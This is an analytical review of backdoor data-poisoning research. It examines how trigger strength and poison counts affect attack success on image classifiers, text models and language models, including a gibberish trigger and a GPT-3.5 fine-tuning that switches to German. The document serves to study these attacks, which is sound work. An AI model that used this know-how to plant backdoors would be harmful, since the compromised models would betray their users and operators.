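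Warping is irregular for another reason. The distortion is periodic, so increasing it can bring the image closer to an earlier state. The attack on a CelebA model trained at a warping strength of 0.4 succeeded 98.89% of the time at a test strength of 0.6, 44.39% at 1.0 and 85.42% at 1.6. The success rate trends upward over a wider range of test strengths. Attacks using JPEG compression had little success on MNIST and GTSRB except at the strongest settings. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small files in those datasets, which compression hardly changes, leaving the trigger too weak to learn.

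### Object detectors, text and real stickers

Lin and colleagues ran three smaller checks beyond digital image classification. The first used YOLOv5, a program that finds and labels objects in photographs, with the cartoon overlay as the trigger. At a test opacity of 0.1, the attack succeeded 83.97% of the time on the model trained at 0.07 opacity and 23.95% of the time on the one trained at 0.3.

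For text, the researchers chose "first" as a hidden trigger word. They mixed its numerical representation with that of a word that would suit the sentence, and used the real word closest to the mixture as the trigger. The mixing proportions set the trigger's strength. With the test trigger at its weakest, raising the training trigger from its weakest to its strongest setting lowered the attack's success rate from 82.99% to 56.37% on SST2, from 76.78% to 52.69% on IMDB and from 67.71% to 26.49% on AG News, a set of news items in four categories. Guessing would score about 50% on the first two and 25% on the third, so the backdoor had almost stopped working. The comparison with images is loose because changing the strength here can change the word, and so the trigger itself.

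In the third check, Lin and colleagues trained models on digital triggers, then tested them on photographs of objects with stickers of various sizes, or taken through pink plastic sheets of various opacities. The attack worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the training trigger and failed when it was weaker, and success was generally lower than with digital triggers. They illustrate this with example photographs, so it is more of a demonstration than a measurement. Like the 2020 study, it varies only the test trigger for a given model.

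### Clean accuracy

Lower model quality doesn't explain why a stronger training trigger can weaken an attack. Across trigger strengths, clean accuracy was less than 2% below that of a model trained without poison, and the drop tended to be larger for weaker triggers. Lin and colleagues reason that a model learns a strong trigger easily, so the false labels interfere less with its ordinary task. The models with the narrowest backdoors therefore also tend to score highest when a defender runs a routine accuracy check. Strong training triggers also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because strongly marked training samples are generally easier to filter out.

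The CIFAR-10 models reached only 83.5% to 87.5% clean accuracy, while the backdoored ResNet-34 in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* reached 94.1% on the same dataset. If a ResNet-18 were trained longer or better, attack success might drop at different opacities.

### Is it overfitting?

Lin and colleagues describe the fall as overfitting, meaning that a model trained on a strong trigger becomes too specialized to that strength. To support this, they examined two backdoored models, one trained at an opacity of 0.4 and the other at 1.0. They used an existing method to identify the neurons involved in the backdoor, then recorded how strongly those neurons responded to clean images and to images with a patch at opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

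As the test patch became more opaque, the responses to patched images separated further from the responses to clean ones. As the training patch became more opaque, the two sets of responses moved closer together. The result also held after they replaced the networks' usual activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. A second analysis reduced a model's internal representation of each image to a position on a map. Images with a fully opaque patch formed a tight cluster, while those with a half-opaque patch spread out more and lay closer to clean images. (The paper gives the training opacity of this model as 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another.)

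These measurements show where in the network the failure occurs, but not how training caused it. If a model classifies a faintly patched truck as a truck, its backdoor neurons are almost certainly responding differently than they do to a full patch. The measurements would look much the same whether the cause was overfitting or something else.

The grid is consistent with a simpler explanation. The poisoned training set contains images with no patch and images with a patch of one fixed opacity, but nothing in between, so a model can fit the data perfectly with a threshold anywhere between the two. If the threshold is about midway, a stronger training patch raises it, and the model treats an image with a faint test patch as clean. The figures below come from linear interpolation between neighbouring cells of the CIFAR-10 grid.

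| Training opacity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test opacity at which success passes 50% | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The crossing point is between 43% and 52% of the training opacity in all six models, close to midway. The same calculation for MNIST gives 44% to 58%. SimpleViT's boundary must be much lower, since the model trained at full opacity still succeeded 70.24% of the time at an opacity of 0.2. This is possible because the training data don't determine where the boundary lies. These results don't prove the explanation, but such a boundary would cause the fall in success without overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. The models here did extremely well on new images with the training trigger.

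Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lilith* that a high success rate on the training trigger "may reflect memorization of the poisoning artifact" and doesn't show whether the behaviour carries over to other triggers. They therefore measure how far the success rate falls from the training trigger to triggers absent from training. With a patch at opacity 0.2 as the only other trigger, the gap is about 90 points for the CIFAR-10 model trained at full opacity (99.98% against 9.90%) and about 10 points for the one trained at 0.3 (98.72% against 88.95%). The first model would score slightly higher on the usual test, which uses the same patch in training and testing.

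These results don't show memorisation in the strict sense, though. A model that had memorised one exact patch would not react to any other, but the model trained at full opacity still reacted to 84.39% of patches at 0.6 opacity. It had learned to react to a range of strengths with a lower limit. As Feng and colleagues point out, Lin and colleagues changed only the strength of a known trigger, so we can't use their grids to predict what happens when the test trigger looks completely different.

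### A two-class experiment with 25 repetitions

The ResNet-18 experiment by Flynn and colleagues is narrower than the grid study but statistically stronger. They pooled the 12,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles and split them at random into about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. They added the trigger to about 480 of the training airplanes (5% of the training set) and labelled these "automobile". They tried 20 training strengths, from 0 to 1.5, on each of 25 different splits, for a total of 500 trained models.

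The trigger adds the same amount to the red, green and blue values of four pixels in the top left corner, so it changes 12 numbers. Flynn and colleagues measure its strength as the length of that change, treated as a vector:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{12\,\delta^2} \approx 3.46\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the amount added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The test strength is fixed at 0.5, which makes $\delta$ about 0.14, or 37 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The strongest training trigger adds about 110 steps.

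Each point is an average over 25 splits, so one odd training run is unlikely to have produced the rise and fall in attack success. Flynn and colleagues also plotted the curve for other test strengths to check that its shape was not specific to 0.5. The rise in clean accuracy matches the trend Lin and colleagues found across their triggers.

The experiment also addresses a possible objection to the opacity results. A fully opaque patch hides the pixels beneath it, unlike a faint one, so the training images differ in more than trigger strength. Flynn and colleagues added their trigger to the image instead of blending it in, so the original pixel values still contributed to the resulting image, and attack success still declined.

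Flynn and colleagues also tested 20 trigger patterns while keeping both strengths at 0.5. Some patterns resembled the ways ordinary images differ a lot from one another, and others resembled the ways they hardly differ. The attack worked best with the second kind. Two triggers of the same strength can therefore have quite different effects, and the peak for one trigger is a poor guide to where it will be for another. The existence of a peak may be more general, since the researchers also prove that one must occur in a linear model under certain assumptions.

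## Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. A trigger changes the score by its strength times its learned weight. Suppose the poisoned examples need 3 extra points for the model to give them their false label. A training trigger of strength 10 needs a weight of 0.3 to add those points, while one of strength 30 needs only 0.1. Once the model classifies the poisoned examples easily, their loss is small and they no longer cause much change in the weights, so the trigger's weight stays small. A test trigger of strength 5 then adds 1.5 points if the training trigger had strength 10, but only 0.5 if it had strength 30.

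A very weak training trigger fails for a different reason. At strength 0.1 the model would need a weight of 30, which is so large that small random variations in the trigger pixels would distort its scores on ordinary inputs. Training therefore produces a smaller weight, and the model still assigns many of the poisoned examples to their true class. As a result, the weight is largest at some intermediate strength. Flynn and colleagues prove this for a family of linear models, the simplest of which can be solved by hand.

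### Two clouds of data points

In their model, an input is a list $x$ of $p$ numbers, such as pixel values, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. Inputs scatter around a point $\mu$ in class +1 and around $-\mu$ in class −1. In both classes the scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction.

The attacker takes a share $\phi$ of the training set, all from class −1, adds $\alpha v$ to each of these inputs and changes their labels to +1. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $\alpha$ is the training trigger strength.

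The classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers +1 when the score $\theta^\top x$ is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which discourages large weights and is known as regularisation. The loss depends only on the score multiplied by the label, a number that is positive when the model agrees with the label. It is therefore convenient to multiply each input by its label at the start and work with $z = yx$. Ordinary examples of both classes then form a single cloud around $\mu$, while the poisoned examples form a smaller one around $\alpha v - \mu$:

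$$z \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal N(\mu,\, C) & \text{with probability } 1-\phi \\ \mathcal N(\alpha v-\mu,\, C) & \text{with probability } \phi \end{cases}$$

The attack's outcome depends on two properties of the trained weights. Benign alignment, $h_\mu = \mu^\top\theta$, measures how strongly the weights point along the direction that separates the true classes. Trigger alignment, $h_v = v^\top\theta$, measures how strongly they point along the trigger. A test trigger of strength $t$ adds $t\,h_v$ to the score.

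### Solving the simplest case by hand

The algebra is easiest with the squared loss, $\frac12(1-\theta^\top z)^2$, which is zero when the score times the label is exactly 1. Let the data vary equally in all directions ($C$ is the identity matrix), let $\mu$ have length 1 and be perpendicular to $v$, and assume unlimited training data and no regularisation. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

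$$\mathbb E[zz^\top]\,\theta = \mathbb E[z]$$

Only two coordinates matter, the one along $\mu$ and the one along $v$, because $z$ averages zero in every other direction and the model learns no weight there. In these coordinates the ordinary cloud is centred on $(1, 0)$ and the poisoned cloud on $(-1, \alpha)$. The averages give two equations in two unknowns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -\phi\alpha \\ -\phi\alpha & 1+\phi\alpha^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_\mu \\ h_v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-2\phi \\ \phi\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

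The 2 in the corner is the variance, 1, plus the squared distance of either centre from zero along $\mu$, also 1. The determinant of the matrix is $D = 2(1+\phi\alpha^2) - \phi^2\alpha^2 = 2+\phi(2-\phi)\alpha^2$, and the solution is

$$h_\mu = \frac{1-2\phi+\phi(1-\phi)\alpha^2}{D}, \qquad h_v = \frac{\phi\alpha(3-2\phi)}{D}$$

The more general formulas of Flynn and colleagues reduce to these under the same simplifications. For a small $\alpha$, $D$ is close to 2 and $h_v$ grows in proportion to the trigger strength. For a large $\alpha$, the $\alpha^2$ in the denominator takes over and $h_v$ shrinks roughly as $1/\alpha$. It is largest when the two terms of $D$ are equal, which happens at

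$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\phi(2-\phi)}}$$

With 5% of the training set poisoned, $\alpha^*$ is 4.53 standard deviations of the data. The two class centres are 2 standard deviations apart.

The second equation also explains the peak. Let $m = \alpha h_v - h_\mu$ be the average score of the poisoned training examples, whose target is 1. The equation then becomes

$$h_v = \phi\,\alpha\,(1-m)$$

Trigger alignment is the poisoned share times the trigger strength times the average shortfall, which is the average distance between a poisoned example's score and its target. A stronger trigger reduces the shortfall. When $\alpha$ goes from 4.5 to 10, the trigger strength rises by a factor of 2.2, but the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 3.0, from 0.730 to 0.247, so trigger alignment falls.

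### From alignment to success rates

An attack on this model succeeds when an input from class −1, with the trigger added, gets a positive score. Flynn and colleagues give the probability as

$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score. In the simple case, $\sigma^2 = h_\mu^2 + h_v^2$. At a training strength of 10, for example, $h_v$ is 0.123, $h_\mu$ is 0.481 and $\sigma$ is 0.496. A test trigger of strength 5 gives $\Phi(0.274)$, or 61%.

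The next table repeats the calculation for four training strengths with 5% of the data poisoned. The numbers follow from the formulas above and do not appear in the paper.

| Training strength | Benign alignment | Trigger alignment | Shortfall of poisoned examples | Success, test strength 5 | Success, test strength = training strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.069 | 1.383 | 41% | 20% |
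| 4.5 | 0.468 | 0.164 | 0.730 | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.481 | 0.123 | 0.247 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 39% | 97% |

With the test trigger's strength fixed at 5, the attack's success rate rises from 41% to 76% and then drops to 39% as the training trigger gets stronger. If the same four models are tested with a trigger that gets stronger along with the training trigger, the success rate keeps rising.

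A model trained without poison would give the attacker's answer on 15.9% of inputs with the trigger. At a training strength of 20, the attack still succeeds much more often than that, and even at 100 its success rate would be about 20%. As the training strength increases further, the success rate approaches 15.9% but stays above it.

In the plane of the two coordinates, the boundary between the classes is a straight line through the origin, and poisoning tilts it. The tilt is 8.7 degrees at a training strength of 1, 19.3 at 4.5, 14.4 at 10 and 8.3 at 20. At any given test strength, a larger tilt makes the attack more successful. The best training strength therefore maximises $h_v/h_\mu$. It equals $\sqrt{(1-2\phi)/(\phi(1-\phi))}$, or 4.35, whatever the test strength. This is slightly below 4.53 because benign alignment is still rising at that point. The CIFAR-10 grid of Lin and colleagues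 has a similar pattern. Among the training opacities tabulated above, 0.3 gave the best or equal-best result at all five test opacities.

### Other losses and other data

Classifiers rarely train on the squared loss, which penalises a model for being too confident in a correct answer. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side, but more and more slowly. An example's pull is proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 0.5 at a score of 0, 0.0067 at a score of 5 and 0.000045 at a score of 10.

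For losses of this kind, Flynn and colleagues prove that trigger alignment is greatest at a finite training strength and tends to zero as the strength $\alpha$ increases. With the logistic loss, it shrinks at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$, up to a constant factor. If the slope of the loss shrinks more slowly, like $1/s^{1+\epsilon}$ at a score of $s$, the guaranteed rate is only $\alpha^{-\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)}$. They prove that the curve has a single peak for the squared loss, but not for these losses, where it may have one peak or several.

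For plentiful data, there is a proof of a stronger result, that the whole model returns to its unpoisoned state. The proof takes the weights learned from the clean examples alone and adds a weight of $1/\sqrt\alpha$ along the trigger, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in training. This raises the poisoned examples' scores by $\sqrt\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the added weight is only 0.01, but the scores rise by 100 and the loss on the poisoned examples almost disappears. Because such a small change to the clean weights nearly eliminates this loss, the weights that minimise the total loss can't be far from the clean ones.

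These results assume some regularisation and a convex loss, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, both directly and through correlations in the data. The theorems about limited data hold in the limit where the number of input values $p$ and the number of training examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio.

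### Why quiet directions are the most vulnerable

The position and height of the peak depend on how much ordinary inputs vary along the trigger. The more they vary, the more noise a large weight on the trigger adds to every score, and the smaller training keeps that weight. Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that, at a given training strength, trigger alignment is greatest along the direction in which the data vary least. For logistic regression and the ResNet-18, they have only numerical evidence.

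If the standard deviation along the trigger in the worked example is 0.5 instead of 1, trigger alignment peaks at a training strength of 2.26 instead of 4.53, and its maximum doubles to 0.328. At that peak, a test trigger of strength 5 succeeds 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the peak is at 9.06, where the same test trigger succeeds only 45% of the time. A training strength of 9 is therefore close to the best choice when the standard deviation is 2, but about four times too strong when it is 0.5, even though both triggers change the input by the same amount.

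### Why clean accuracy rises

Clean accuracy in the model is $\Phi(h_\mu/\sigma)$. Increasing the training strength raises $h_\mu$, but a larger $h_\mu$ also makes the scores vary more, which raises $\sigma$. If nothing else contributes to the variation, $h_\mu$ cancels out and accuracy stays the same. With unlimited data and a negligible trigger weight, the worked example would have an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, at every training strength.

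Real training sets are limited, so the weights also contain random errors from estimation. Flynn and colleagues call the resulting variance in the score the noise floor, $\zeta$. When the trigger weight is negligible, the simple case gives

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sqrt{h_\mu^2+\zeta}}\right)$$

This does increase with $h_\mu$, because the useful part of the score grows while the noise stays put. Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.05, about a fifth of the total variance. As the training trigger goes from zero strength to very strong, $h_\mu$ rises from 0.45 to 0.487 and accuracy from 81.5% to 81.8%. (This treats $\zeta$ as constant, though in the full theory it can change with the training strength.)

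Flynn and colleagues estimated the noise floor for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Each image has 3,072 pixel values and the training set has about 9,600 images, a ratio of 0.32. The noise floor made up 19.67% of the variance in the score and the class direction 79.93%, which leaves less than 0.5% for the trigger. A theory that assumed unlimited data would omit the noise floor and so would not explain why accuracy rises.

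The steady rise in clean accuracy also depends on the trigger making up such a small share of what the model learns. In the worked example, that share reaches 11% at a training strength of 4.5, and clean accuracy dips from 84.1% to 82.7% before recovering to 83.9% at a strength of 20. If the trigger's share is large, a stronger training trigger can therefore lower clean accuracy before raising it.

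### Theorems in which a stronger trigger helps

Two other groups have proved results that seem to contradict the peak. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, conclude that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful. In their model, the attacker shifts a share $\phi$ of the inputs by a vector $\eta$ and gives all of them the target label. They then bound the poisoned model's expected loss on triggered inputs:

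$$R_{\text{trigger}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\phi} + K\left(\frac{T(\|\eta\|/4)}{\phi}\right)^{q}$$

$R_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected loss on new data poisoned in the same way, and $K$ and $q$ are constants that depend on the loss. $T(r)$ is the probability that a clean input lies more than $r$ from the centre of its class along the trigger direction. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, $T$ falls from 32% for a trigger of length 4 to 4.6% for length 8. As the trigger gets longer, fewer clean inputs look like triggered ones, and a flexible enough model can treat the two groups separately.

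The shift $\eta$ is the same in training and at test time. The theorem therefore describes the last column of the table above, where success also rises. Wang and colleagues tested their prediction with a small square patch on CIFAR-10, and the share of triggered images given the target label rose from 51% to 99% as the patch's pixel value went from 1 to 30. Clean accuracy rose too, from 82% to 93%. (The pixel value is a doubtful measure of strength on photographs, though. According to the paper the patch replaces the original pixels, and a nearly black square is already conspicuous against a bright sky.)

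The two papers agree where they address the same question. For Gaussian data, Wang and colleagues also find that the most effective trigger points along the direction of least variance. They show that a trigger in that direction must grow in length at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, for the attack to succeed by their definition. A training set of a million examples therefore needs a trigger only 1.4 times as long as a training set of a thousand does. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it works.

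The other result, from *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), is a proof that one sufficiently long poisoned example can plant a backdoor, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual training data. The paper's linear classifier uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score times its label reaches 1. While this product is below 1 for the poisoned example, the example pulls on the weights, and a longer example pulls harder. Beyond a certain length, its pull outweighs any opposing pull from the clean data, so training can only finish with the product at 1 or above.

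The theorem can require a very long poisoned example. Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples of length at most 1, each has a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 with the poisoned example, and the regularisation constant is 1. To meet the theorem's condition, the poisoned example must then be more than 100 times as long as any clean one. Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples were enough on real datasets.

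At test time, the attacker adds $B$ times the whole poisoned example to the input, where $B$ is the largest score the model can give. This raises the score by at least $B$, so even an input that started at $-B$ ends at zero or above and gets the attacker's answer. The test trigger is thus proportional to the training example, and is at least as strong when $B \geq 1$.

| Work | Test trigger strength | Result of strengthening the training trigger |
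|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Fixed | Trigger alignment peaks, then declines |
| Wang and colleagues | Equal to the training strength | Bound on the attacker's error shrinks |
| Peinemann and colleagues | $B$ times the training strength | Success is guaranteed beyond a certain length |

The one-poison construction would probably backfire too if the test trigger had to stay small. The hinge loss does not push the poisoned example's score much above 1, so if the example has length 100, the weight in its direction should be about 0.01. A test trigger of strength 5 in the same direction would add only about 0.05 to the score.

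Wang's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the definition of success only requires the poisoned model's error to stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's as the dataset grows. If that constant is very large, the backdoor might still fail often. The bound is uninformative for very small doses, since with one poisoned example among $n$ the first term is multiplied by $n$.

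### Testing the assumptions

The Gaussian assumption works well for linear models. Flynn and colleagues measured the mean and covariance of real airplane and automobile images and generated Gaussian data with the same statistics. They trained logistic regression on both kinds of data, with 25 repetitions. The results closely matched each other and the theoretical prediction, including the peak in trigger alignment. Photographs are far from Gaussian, but the mean and covariance seem to determine most of the attack's effect on a linear classifier.

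Assuming that the trigger is orthogonal to the class difference is reasonable for an arbitrary patch, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The assumption could fail for a trigger that resembles the target class, and the consequences then depend on the loss. If $v$ and $\mu$ have a cosine of 0.3 in the worked example, the trigger succeeds 69% of the time at a test strength of 5 even without poisoning. According to the paper's exact formulas, training with a trigger of strength 4.5 raises the success rate to 92%, but training with one of strength 20 results in a rate of 43%, which is lower than without poisoning.

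The squared loss causes this extreme form of backfiring. If a model already favours the trigger, it gives a strongly triggered example a score far above 1. The squared loss penalises that score as an error, so training removes the weight on the trigger. The logistic loss has no such penalty, so with plentiful data, a very strong trigger that the model already favours would leave the model close to its unpoisoned state, and the attack's success rate would return to about 69%.

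This explanation is much less certain for neural networks than for linear models. In the worked example, doubling the training strength can never reduce trigger alignment by more than half. If a linear model had a clean accuracy of 84% and the attack succeeded 89% of the time at a fixed test strength, halving the trigger alignment would still leave the success rate at about 55%. But on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was similar, Lin and colleagues found that doubling the training opacity from 0.3 to 0.6 reduced the success rate from 88.95% to 11.12%. The comparison is rough because their task had ten classes and a different loss, but the attack's success rate fell far more than this linear model allows.

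A network can produce such a cliff because its internal features can switch on only when a patch passes a certain brightness, whereas a linear model has one fixed weight per pixel. The linear theory may therefore correctly predict the direction of the effect in a network but predict its size poorly. The theory also doesn't cover more than two classes, which Flynn and colleagues list as future work.

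Their paper is a recent preprint and contains two numerical inconsistencies. The caption of the noise-floor table gives the poisoned share as 5%, while the appendix gives 10% for the same calculation. The same table lists the trigger's contribution as 0.003 out of a total of about 6, which is about 0.05%, not the printed 0.46%. Neither discrepancy affects the theorems, and the trigger's contribution is negligible either way, but readers should treat the 19.67% figure as approximate.

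### Weak pull or overfitting?

The attack's success can fall without overfitting, which is the explanation Lin and colleagues give. In the worked example, success falls from 76% to 39% even though the training data is unlimited, so there are no chance patterns from a limited sample to fit.

The theory fits better with a boundary that rises with the strength of the training trigger. In a linear model, half of the triggered inputs get the attacker's answer at a test strength of $h_\mu/h_v$. This boundary is 3.9 for a training strength of 10 and 6.9 for a training strength of 20, or 39% and 34% of the training strength, and it settles at 33% for very strong triggers. In the CIFAR-10 grid, the boundary was between 43% and 52% of the training strength. A smaller weight on the trigger and a higher boundary describe the same change, since a trigger with half the weight has to be twice as strong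 to have the same effect.

The neuron measurements of Lin and colleagues fit either weak gradients from easy examples or specialisation to the strong trigger, but changing the loss function could distinguish the two. If backfiring occurs because the gradients from easy examples become too small, it should be milder with a loss whose gradient shrinks more slowly. When the training strength rises from 100 to 1,000, the upper bound on trigger alignment falls to 15% of its earlier value for the logistic loss, to 46% for a slowly fading loss with $\epsilon = 1$, and to 90% with $\epsilon = 0.1$. These are upper bounds for linear models, so only the ordering would carry over to a network.

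A researcher could train the same network on the same poisoned images using several losses with different slopes. With the test trigger held at a fixed strength, they could then compare how far attack success falls from its peak as the training trigger gets stronger. Each version would need similar clean accuracy and similar success on the full-strength trigger, because otherwise poor training could explain the differences. If the size of the drop clearly followed the slope of the loss, that would support the weak-pull explanation. Specialisation gives no obvious reason for this pattern and might predict the reverse, because the model would spend longer fitting the strong trigger.

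A researcher could also follow one model through training, adding a faint trigger to test images after each pass through the data and recording how much the score for the target class changes. In the worked example, gradient descent from zero weights raises trigger alignment steadily to its final value, so the response to a faint trigger would grow and then level off. If the model were becoming specialised, that response would grow at first and later shrink while the response to the full trigger stayed high. The success rate would be a misleading measure because it can fall during training even in the linear model, as the weights for the true classes take longer to develop and gradually outweigh the trigger.

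## More poisoned samples: when they help and when they hurt the attack

Strengthening the trigger makes each poisoned example easier to learn, which can reduce how much that example changes the weights. Adding another poisoned example leaves the existing ones as they are and changes the weights further, so attack success usually rises with the number of poisoned examples until it levels off.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the level part of this curve. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and as many from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The trigger was a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner, and the attacker wanted every image with the square assigned to class 0. They tested two linear classifiers (logistic regression and a support vector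 machine) and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset and model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.89% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.67% | 98.83% | 98.67% |
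| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 99.28% | 99.50% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |

In three of the six rows, attack success falls slightly as the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 20%. The drops are only one, two and three test images out of about 1,800, and each figure comes from a single random seed, so they are not evidence of backfiring. The largest change is a rise of 39 images, for logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST between 5% and 10%. Even the lowest rate meant 400 poisoned images, already more than the attack needed to succeed, so the table shows almost nothing of how success rises from zero.

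For the linear classifiers, raising the poison rate probably also weakened the trigger. These models received standardised pixels, which means that the program subtracts each pixel's training-set average and divides by its standard deviation. If a corner pixel is black in every clean image and white in a share $\phi$ of the training images, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\phi(1-\phi)}$. If the program recalculates the scaling for each poisoned training set, the step from black to white is then 4.6 standard deviations at a poison rate of 5% but only 2.5 at 20%. The attack's success in these rows stayed high even at the higher poison rates.

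### From failure to plateau in language models

Souly and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100, so the threshold for this attack is somewhere between those numbers. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, well above the 50 that counted as success. The team trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and poison count, so these results are unlikely to come from a lucky run.

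They found a similar curve when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A program that searches for simple formulas fitted the results with

$$S = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the training set. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent $0.9^\beta$ shrinks towards zero and $S$ approaches 100%. For $n = 1{,}000$, the formula gives 11% with 10 poisoned examples, 47% with 20, 77% with 30, 91% with 40 and 97% with 50. Clean data has little influence: a training set a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach 80%.

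The shape of the formula's curve is more trustworthy than its numbers. For the smallest training set, the formula puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas could fit the same data.

There is little evidence that adding poisoned samples can by itself hurt an attack, far less than there is on trigger strength. The clearest measured drop in attack success comes from an experiment published in 2020, with one figure per condition and no measure of chance variation. Other results that look like drops actually concern the gain per sample, the amount of clean data, or a quantity other than attack success.

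### Copies of a single image

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, studied an attack without a trigger. The attacker tries to make the model assign every image to one chosen class, the "supplanter". The attacker alters an image so that a trained network scores it higher for its true class and lower for the supplanter, labels it as the supplanter, and continues training the network on it.

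They measured the result with the change-to-target rate, or CTT. If $s$ is the supplanter class, their definition amounts to

$$\text{CTT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq s}\Big(\mathbb 1[F_{\theta^*}(x_i)=s] - \mathbb 1[F_\theta(x_i)=s]\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ validation images outside the supplanter class. $F_\theta$ is the network before the attack, $F_{\theta^*}$ is the network after it, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if the network assigned 20 of 900 such images to the supplanter class before the attack and 200 after it, the CTT is 20%.

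In one experiment, Zhao and Lao used a low learning rate (the size of each training step) and compensated by copying the single poisoned image. They ran the same test on an older attack, the direct gradient method.

| Copies of the poisoned image | 1 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, their attack | 54.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CTT, their attack | 23.32% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Test error, direct gradient method | 23.4% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
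| CTT, direct gradient method | 11.52% | 10.7% | 10.6% |

By both measures, their attack worked less well with 100 copies than with one. The loss may be larger than the CTT figures suggest, because the published rates don't seem to follow the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, a poisoned CIFAR-10 network has the same test error as the clean one (18.95%), so its CTT should be near zero, but the reported value is 10.35%. Counting all test images assigned to the supplanter, without subtracting anything, would give about 10%. If the rates here were calculated the same way, the poison added about 13 percentage points with one copy and about 7 with 100, so its effect roughly halved.

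Zhao and Lao conclude that copying doesn't help and that the variety of the poisoned data is crucial. A lack of variety explains why copies bring no gain, but not why they would do harm. Training normally averages the loss over a batch, and the average gradient of $k$ identical examples is the gradient of one:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla L(x_p) = \nabla L(x_p)$$

If the batch size was 128, as in another experiment, one copy and 100 copies would both give one training step per pass, and the steps should be identical. Yet the whole fall in test error occurs between these two conditions. With 500 copies there would be four steps per pass, but the error was the same as with 100.

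If the program summed the losses instead of averaging them, 100 copies would produce a step about 100 times as long, which might overshoot, and 500 copies split into batches of 128 would produce steps of similar length. That would fit the pattern, but in the paper's other tests on a single poisoned image, a higher learning rate made the attack more effective. A different number of passes or chance could also explain the result. One figure per condition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the result is better evidence that copies don't help than that they hurt.

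Variety among the poisoned images seems to matter. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Lao mixed 250 different poisoned images with 250 clean ones. The CTT was 76.75%, compared with 16.5% for 500 copies, and the test error was 70.15%, compared with 41.1%, even though this experiment used a learning rate five times lower. The comparison is loose because the supplanter class may have differed.

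That experiment also varied the poison rate and the size of the training set, with these results for CTT:

| Poison rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 training images | 16.00% | 33.46% | 56.83% | 69.46% | 76.75% |
| 1,000 training images | 31.25% | 46.70% | 49.75% | 52.43% | 57.11% |

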